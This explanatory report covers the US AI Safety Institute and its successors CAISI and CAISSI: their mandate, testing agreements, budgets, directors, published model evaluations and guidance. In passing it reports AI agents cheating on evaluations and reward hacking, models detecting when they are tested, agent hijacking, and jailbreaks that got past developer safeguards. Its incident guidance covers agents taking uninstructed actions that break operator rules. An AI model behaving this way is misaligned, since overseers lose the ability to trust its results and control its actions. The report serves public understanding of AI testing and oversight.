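# Track record and influence of the US AI Safety Institute and its successors, CAISI and CAISSI

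## The institute, its changing mandate and its agreements with AI developers

The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a small technical unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It tests advanced AI models, writes voluntary guidance on testing and securing them, and represents the United States among similar bodies abroad.

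The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. Since September 2026, the administration has officially called all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, and the term does not imply a machine that surpasses humans. The core work continued under each new name, so it makes sense to treat all three as one institute.

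Most of that work concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the institute as a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director and has offices in Washington and San Francisco. It has six small teams. Four study cyber abilities, chemistry and biology, the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and the overall state of the frontier in the US and abroad. A fifth measures how AI performs in real workplaces, including its uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with a model's help. The sixth manages partnerships and guidance. None of the teams was hiring at the end of September 2026.

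The institute cannot compel a developer to submit a model, and it cannot block or delay a release. No law sets out its duties. In July 2026, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer, pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at an AI company is legally obliged to listen to the institute's staff. The Commerce Department has stronger tools, and in 2026 it used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer found that the institute had only a peripheral part in that decision.

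### From safety to national security

The founding aims were broad. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* described the first appropriation, in early 2024, as a way to develop standards, tools and tests so that AI systems operate safely. Two Democratic and two Republican senators had asked for the money, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. In their letter, which Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) covered, the senators said they expected the institute to hire staff, speed up work on testing environments and fund joint research. They also wanted the United States to lead in setting universal safety standards.

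Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took a different position in June 2025. In a statement quoted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), he said that censorship and regulation had been introduced "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer face such limits. NIST (2025) said in a presentation that month that the renamed body would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. The institute's current home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's list of duties almost unchanged, with "SI" in place of "AI".

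That list departs from the founding aims in several ways. Evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. The wording favours dangers that evaluators can test for today over more speculative ones, such as a future model escaping its operators' control. In practice the boundary seems loose, because the institute also studies two problems that safety researchers worried about long before 2025. Its agent security team works on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, and the institute has published research on agents that cheat in evaluations.

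The institute now also assesses rival countries' models. It examines what these "adversary" systems can do, how widely other countries adopt them, and whether they contain backdoors or serve as channels for foreign influence. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them, so the institute can test them without the developer's consent. It cannot do this with an unreleased American model.

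The institute's mandate changed most clearly in its international work. In 2024, the senators hoped for common safety standards under American leadership. Since 2025, its instructions have been to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help secure US dominance of international standards.

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan assigned the institute seventeen tasks, by NIST's count, ranging from national security evaluations to voluntary standards and analysis of global competition. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that has estimated the cost of these tasks, notes that they are recommendations with no legal force.

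The renaming left much of the institute's technical work unchanged. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute published experiments on agent hijacking, in which hostile text in an email or file takes control of an AI agent. In slides prepared for its advisory committee in March, NIST (2026) describes that study as part of a continuing programme, which has since added an automated system for finding attacks. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that it has kept testing and researching frontier models since the Biden years. So the renaming changed the institute's stated purpose and added a large new task involving Chinese models, but testing remained central to its work.

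### What developers give and what they get

The institute's access to American frontier models depends on voluntary agreements. These agreements are mainly for pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model's abilities or safeguards before the public can use it. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. NIST's March 2026 slides summarize the terms of the institute's memoranda of understanding (MOUs). The institute gets privileged access to models before and after release. The developer waives its terms of service so that testers can try to jailbreak the model (get around its safeguards with prompts) and probe it for security flaws. In return, the institute shares its results confidentially so that the company can improve its safeguards and both sides can improve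 their test methods. The slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA", where UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute and GSA is the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. It is unclear from this whether three developers had signed by then or only some of the three memoranda were with developers.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also disclosed that the institute had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. NIST did not say which terms had changed or mention OpenAI or Anthropic, which are presumably the earlier partners. By that date, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

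NIST's announcement is the clearest public description of how a test works. Developers often provide a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a refusal to answer a question about a pathogen, for example, shows something about the model's filters but very little about the model's knowledge. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use questions and data that they could not show a company. Feedback passes through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that the institute chairs. In March 2026 its other members were the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

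Companies have their own reasons to sign these agreements. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argued that testing for national security risks needs expertise that only institutes like CAISI and their partner agencies hold. Under its agreement, Microsoft also plans to work with NIST on shared datasets and workflows for adversarial testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. Microsoft signed a separate agreement with UK AISI at the same time. Confidentiality makes these arrangements acceptable to companies, but it also means that outsiders cannot usually see what a test found or whether the developer acted on it.

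CIO Dive, a technology news site, reported in June that NIST had taken down the May announcement without explanation. Transformer also reported the removal and attributed it to the Commerce Department. With two outlets reporting it, the removal is fairly well established, but it is weak evidence that the agreements collapsed. Microsoft had announced its agreement independently, and in late September NIST was still describing leading companies as voluntary partners in pre-release testing.

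The institute works with outside researchers through data agreements and cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), in which a federal laboratory and an outside party work on a shared project. NIST's slides list such agreements with the evaluation group METR, the company Scale AI, the think tank RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities, among others. These agreements give the institute private benchmarks and proprietary data on how AI is spreading through the economy. Another CRADA covers a consortium of more than 290 organisations.

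### Money and staff

Secondary sites give widely different figures for the institute's budget, partly because they mix up requests, ceilings and funding for all of NIST's AI work. The table lists these separately. Its sources are Senate Democrats for 2024; Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*, which quotes the congressional text, for 2026; NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*; and the House Appropriations Committee's report (2026). Federal fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

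| Fiscal year | The institute | All NIST work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million, to set it up | – |
| 2025 | No separate line in NIST's submission; part of a $10 million loan | $51 million, 81 positions |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus the rest of the loan | $56 million, 93 positions |
| 2027, administration's request | $27 million | $73 million, 127 positions |
| 2027, House committee's recommendation | Up to $15 million | – |

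The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool for technology projects. IFP spreads it evenly over 2025 and 2026, which gives about $15 million for 2026, the same figure Transformer reports. NIST's submission lists the existing base as $11 million, slightly more than the appropriation. The House committee's recommended $15 million has not been enacted. It would also have to fund a grant programme on the security and location of AI chips, which would leave less than the full amount for testing.

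NIST's submission has no separate headcount for the institute, whose staff are some of the 93 positions covering all of the agency's AI work in 2026. The request would add 34 positions, including AI research scientists, evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. Most of the technical posts would pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. IFP budgets for $195,200 and thinks the institute would have to pay senior researchers more than that to compete with industry.

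NIST also estimated that the extra money would raise the number of published rapid-testing reports on frontier models in 2027 from four to eight. IFP estimates that carrying out all of the Action Plan's tasks in full would cost $84 million a year. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times the institute's funding and more than three times its staff.

### A run of directors

Elizabeth Kelly, who led the institute under Biden, left in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the institute, but dropped him within days. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

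Press reports and the Commerce Department disagree on whether Burns had really started and who decided to replace him. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the Washington Post reported that the White House forced Burns out once it realised he had worked at Anthropic. Transformer reported that he was removed four days into his tenure. The Commerce Department told a different story, which Mitchell reported for the Daily Signal: Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department gave no specific reason, but the quarrel with Anthropic makes the one the Post reported plausible.

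Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned in July 2026, after three months as director. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department's April statement had introduced him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST director on June 30, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

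No such appointment appears to have followed, which leaves Raman formally in charge of both the institute and the agency above it, though day-to-day authority may lie elsewhere. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Reuters could not immediately reach either side for comment, so this remains a reported plan.

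### How to judge the record

Because the institute has no legal powers, it can have influence only through what others do with its work. Assessing that influence requires knowing what it produced, who used it, and what would have happened anyway. NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations measures only output. Evidence of use would be a developer fixing a flaw the institute found, an agency relying on one of its reports, or a legislature writing its guidance into a bill. It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the institute, because developers also test their own models, hire outside evaluators and give UK AISI access. If UK AISI would have found the same flaw a week later, for example, the institute's work only led to the flaw being found a week sooner.

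## Tests of AI models and what developers changed afterwards

The institute appears to have published full results for only two tests of unreleased American models. It ran both with UK AISI in late 2024, first on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on OpenAI's o1. The models are out of date, but the reports are still the most detailed public account of what the institute does with early access.

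### The joint tests of 2024

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology, cyber, and software and AI development, and also tried to get around its safeguards. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that they ran separate tests and compared the results with those of three reference models: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For OpenAI's o1, they left out the safeguards tests and added the upgraded Claude to the reference models (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The reference models matter because a new model adds little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

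| Test | Updated Claude | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither Claude nor o1 was far ahead of models already available to the public. Some of the score gaps also represent only a few tasks. On the 40 public cyber challenges, Claude trailed the best reference model by one task (2.5 points), and o1 led by four (10 points). The formula in the o1 report gives o1's score a standard error of about eight points.

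In biology, Claude did about as well as the reference models and usually worse than human experts, though it sometimes beat the experts when given bioinformatics software. With similar software, o1 came close to experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI withheld its own biology findings on both models. The US institute also found that publicly available jailbreaks defeated the safeguards of the Claude version it tested in most cases.

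The testers had limited time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and the early version of o1 had trouble using software tools. US AISI and UK AISI therefore warned that the scores might understate what the model could do. They added that the results did not indicate whether any model was safe or fit for release. Both developers received findings before launch, but there is no public sign that either changed its model in response.

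### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

NIST's May 2026 figure of more than 40 evaluations covers work under the agreements with developers, both before and after the models were released. NIST did not break it down by company, year or type of test. By then the institute had published evaluations of five models or groups of models: the two American ones, several DeepSeek models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. At most one evaluation in eight was made public if the count includes all five, and at most one in twenty if it leaves out the Chinese models, which can be tested without an agreement.

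NIST's publication list shows three more model evaluations since May, all of Chinese models. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* suggested a deliberate restriction on publishing but reported that testing continued. The article is a weak source for a claim about government policy, and any restriction clearly did not cover evaluations of Chinese models.

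Unpublished tests can still inform the government, mainly through the TRAINS Taskforce. The US AI Safety Institute set up the taskforce in November 2024, and the departments that joined brought in ten national laboratories and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Members agreed to lend experts and technical infrastructure, develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments. The taskforce covers subjects from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities, according to US AISI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

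Most of this work is not public, but the o1 report gives one example of what other agencies contribute. Specialists from CISA and the National Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts at the cyber challenges and commented on how realistic the tasks were and what the model's strengths might mean for real operations. A success rate alone cannot show this, and the institute would struggle to hire enough people with the experience to judge it.

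### What developers fixed

The best evidence that the institute's tests changed anything comes from two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on September 12, 2025. Both companies reported that government testers had found ways past their security protections or safeguards.

CAISI found two of these flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of being told, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI had early access to the product but was testing the released version by the time it reported the flaws, so the fix could not have delayed the launch. OpenAI had not caught the flaws in its own checks before release, which suggests that CAISI made a difference.

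UK AISI did the work on biological safeguards that OpenAI described. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI's testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters or correcting how it enforced its policies. Most of OpenAI's documented pre-release fixes therefore followed UK AISI's findings.

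CAISI and the UK AISI tested several versions of the filters that guard Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, some of them before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) attributes the findings to "government red-teamers" without separating the two institutes, which makes it harder to divide the credit. Anthropic patched some weaknesses, and after one finding it restructured the safeguards instead of just blocking that one attack. It did not say how long any of this work took.

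Two weeks later, CAISI (2025) described the improvements at both companies as a result of its own research and evaluations, completed in partnership with UK AISI. That gives CAISI too much credit, because UK AISI did much of the OpenAI work. Everyone who has described these fixes also had a reason to present the collaboration as a success. Still, OpenAI named the product, who found the problem and how long the fix took, which makes its account of CAISI's work more convincing than general thanks would be.

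Neither company mentioned delaying a release. In June 2026 the government took a leading model off the market, but it used export controls, in which the institute played only a minor part. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later a directive barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not separate citizens from non-citizens. Access returned on July 1, after the company dealt with a jailbreak that worried the White House, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

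Developers also publish system cards, which describe the testing behind a new model. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* named both institutes and METR as outside testers of the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did not credit any particular change to their tests. In its 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained its safeguards in terms of its own Preparedness Framework, under which it treated all three versions of the model as "High" capability in cyber and in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI set that threshold and decided what followed from it, whatever outside testers contributed.

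### How the institute assesses a Chinese model

The institute publishes much more about Chinese models. Its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on June 16, shows the method well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used nine current benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, to measure ability:

- **Cyber:** ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and CTF-Archive, a set of 285 security puzzles.
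- **Software:** PortBench, the institute's private test of translating programs into other programming languages, and SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of 489 real programming problems.
- **Science:** FrontierScience and GPQA Diamond, two sets of expert-level questions.
- **Mathematics:** three sets of problems based on advanced high school competitions.

Some of the results, with standard errors, were as follows. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model with restricted access.

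| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | – | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
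| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

To turn such scores into a single comparison, the institute borrows item response theory from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results from 15 benchmarks (six of them older) and 35 models. It then rescales ability so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving any given task. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI scored that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek has an even chance.

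Finally, CAISI looks for an earlier American model with about the same ability. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts it about six months behind. In a separate calculation for cyber, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a gap of about four months. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that on coding its model fell between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

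CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out. The caution is justified because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score within the margin of error on most of the benchmarks they share. The widest gap is on CTF-Archive, where DeepSeek's score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak, but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. It resisted agent hijacking better than other open-weight models. CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers run, and GLM-5.2 without any, as someone who downloaded it would use it. The comparison is fair for products as people use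 them, but it is weaker evidence of how well each developer trained the model itself. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so these results show only the minimum potential for misuse.

The institute assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 more quickly, publishing joint cyber results with UK AISI on July 23, 2026, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to make the weights public. This gave defenders some warning before anyone could download the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier report had given GLM-5.2 about 21% on the same benchmark, and sampling error would not easily explain the difference.

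In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks would be harder to attack. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because it is based only on ExploitBench.

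In August Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3, which the institute also assessed. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, and in its own tests the model beat Fable 5 at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The two GLM releases were only two months apart, so a lag measured in June may have been out of date by August.

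### Disputes over the Chinese assessments

The first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, is the easiest to criticise as political. Lutnick introduced it by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with their technical ability.

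The later reports are good evidence against the charge that CAISI's measurements are biased against Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 it was reporting that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also checked its set-up by reproducing some of the company's own results. The criticism still applies to Lutnick's presentation, and to the choice to publish weaknesses mainly in Chinese models.

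Private benchmarks also make CAISI's findings harder to verify. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's. Much of the difference came from tests that outsiders cannot fully check, including PortBench and a private set of abstract reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. The case for keeping tests private is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates scores. CAISI also said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. That rules out picking tests to suit a conclusion, but does not show that the chosen tests represent what people use AI for.

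The choice of tests affects the estimated lag. Abstract reasoning carried a fifth of the weight in the DeepSeek evaluation, and V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 against 79% for GPT-5.5. The GLM-5.2 assessment left out abstract reasoning. Some of the apparent narrowing from eight months to six may therefore come from the change of tests, especially since the two Chinese models scored similarly on the benchmarks they shared.

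Other groups' estimates differ partly because they measure different things. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind leading closed models, but only in cyber. UK AISI separates short tests of particular cyber skills from long attacks on simulated networks, which a model has to plan and carry out by itself. GLM-5.2, for example, was only about four months behind on CAISI's cyber benchmarks, but it reached step 11 of 32 on average in the simulated company network used for Kimi K3. A single figure in months doesn't show that difference, so it is a poor guide to how soon an open-weight model could attack a network unaided.

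### What other evaluators publish

Since December 2024, the institute's most detailed public figures on American models have appeared as comparisons in its reports on Chinese models. For example, the GLM-5.2 report gives nine benchmark scores for Mythos Preview. Readers cannot tell from these figures what the institute concluded about an American model's risks or what it asked the developer to fix.

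UK AISI also keeps some findings private and has published results for open-weight models, but it has been more open about its work with American companies. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged overall that the company's biological safeguards had become substantially stronger during testing, and that someone trying to defeat them would probably be banned.

METR goes further in judging developers publicly. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also told readers that it had seen examples, omitted from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker. An evaluator can therefore publish a critical verdict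 and still protect a company's confidential material. The institute does not appear to have published such a verdict on any American developer.

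## Guidance documents, shared benchmarks and the international network

Most of the institute's test results are confidential, but its guidance is public and voluntary, and anyone can use it without signing an agreement. NIST usually publishes a guidance document first as a public draft. Companies, researchers and advocacy groups send comments, often over two or three months, and NIST revises the document, sometimes through a second draft, before publishing a final version.

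The institute has also published finished reports on research questions and, with other agencies, advice on handling incidents.

| Document | Subject | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Preventing misuse of powerful models | Drafts in July 2024 and January 2025; apparently never finished |
| AI 800-2 | Running benchmark tests | Draft in January 2026; comments closed March 31 |
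| AI 800-3 | Statistics of benchmark scores | Published February 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published March 2026 |
| Key practices | Incidents during training and testing | Published October 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Draft in November 2026; comments due February 22, 2027 |

### The misuse guidance that stayed a draft

AI 800-1, the institute's first major guidance document, covers dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models that could also help someone cause serious harm. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, a summary by the audit firm BABL AI, lists the main advice in the first draft. The draft said that developers should anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, and measure and deal with the risk of misuse before release. It also said they should report regularly on how they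 manage these risks. The suggested safeguards included filtering the training data and limiting access to some of the model's abilities.

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on that draft. In response, NIST added an appendix on ways to evaluate models, among other changes. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The group has an interest in claiming credit, but the comment process clearly gave outsiders some influence over the text. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed a clearer statement of the draft's limits but pointed out that the guidance did not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination (CDT, 2025).

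Comments on the second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), closed in March 2025, three months before the institute became CAISI. A year later NIST still listed both versions as current drafts, and it has not announced a final version in its news about the institute since then. The change of mandate may explain why the work stalled, but the subject was probably not the problem, since deliberate misuse fits Lutnick's list of "demonstrable risks" well.

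AI 800-1 could have shaped what companies do even as a draft. But practices at OpenAI and Anthropic that match the draft are poor evidence of the institute's influence, because both companies had published frameworks for managing severe risks in 2023, before the first draft came out. The draft had more to offer developers that did not yet have a framework.

### How to run and score a benchmark

The January 2026 draft of AI 800-2 covers benchmark tests that software runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three steps: decide what the test is for and choose benchmarks to match, run the test, then analyse and report the results. The draft draws on the institute's experience of testing models with American developers. It is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, though NIST also wanted comments from people who use the results to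 decide which AI systems to buy.

One of the comments, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), included findings on how reliably AI agents perform. An average score can hide inconsistency, so an agent that completes a task on seven runs out of ten may look impressive in a benchmark table and still be too unreliable to pay invoices.

AI 800-3 addresses the narrower question of how much to trust a score. Evaluators usually report a single percentage, but NIST's *New Report* on the document explains that this figure can mean two things. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger population of similar questions. The two estimates can be equal but have very different error bars.

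Take an invented example. A test has 100 questions. A model always gets 60 of them right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 20, so its expected score is 70%. If the 100 questions are the whole test, chance affects only the 20 uncertain ones. The standard error is

√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2 questions, or 2.2 percentage points,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.4 points.

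If the questions are a sample, chance also affects which questions ended up in the test. Another 100 might include more of the kind that the model always gets wrong. The standard error is then

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points,

and the interval is about ±9 points. Running the test ten times and averaging the scores reduces the first standard error to 0.7 points but the second only to 4.1, because repetition adds no new questions. A rival model's five-point lead could therefore be clear on this test and still be too small to show that it would do better on new questions.

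NIST therefore wants evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they mean and what they assume about the questions. It also demonstrates a third method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A GLMM treats the difficulties of the questions as draws from a wider population, and it resembles the item response formula the institute uses to compare American and Chinese models. In NIST's tests of 22 models on three benchmarks, GLMMs often gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did. However, they need more assumptions, and the extra precision is real only if those assumptions are roughly right.

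The method also produced information about the tests themselves. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. On two sets of reasoning tasks, models averaged about 83%, but they were more consistent from run to run on questions about simple tables than on questions about logical fallacies, a difference the average doesn't show.

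The institute's own error bars match the wider, "sample" interpretation. The second formula reproduces the standard errors it gave for GLM-5.2 on the CTF-Archive security puzzles in its July report and for o1 in the 2024 tests, so the institute was calculating errors this way before AI 800-3 came out. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that it published an alternative, the HiBayES statistical framework for evaluations with a layered structure, in May 2025. AI 800-3 is probably most useful as a clear explanation from a measurement agency, since the underlying methods were already available.

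Better statistics cannot correct for a model that cheats. For example, an agent that finds the answer to a security puzzle online has not shown that it can break into a system. The institute has published a post on cheating in agent evaluations, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. That finding supports the institute's concern but does not show that UK AISI was following the institute's advice.

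### Monitoring systems and handling incidents

Testing an AI system before release cannot show everything it will do afterwards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems can respond differently to the same input and that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. The report, AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025, which involved about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

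Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether a system works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has on society. They find weak arrangements for sharing incident information, too few trusted methods, and little research on detecting deceptive behaviour. They also list open questions, such as how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones.

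The report describes these problems but does not tell companies how to solve them, so it is more useful as a research agenda than as a manual. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance. Reviewers from UK AISI, the Partnership on AI and CDT helped improve the report. Half of its eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out, which may make it harder to turn the agenda into practical advice.

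*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) is much more direct. The institute wrote it with the National Security Agency and CISA, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. The definition excludes agent hijacking, because an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden text is still following an instruction. It includes actions outside computing, such as making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine.

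The ten practices follow the course of an incident:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitors themselves.
- **Respond:** collect evidence, and limit or shut down the activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent.
- **Report:** coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

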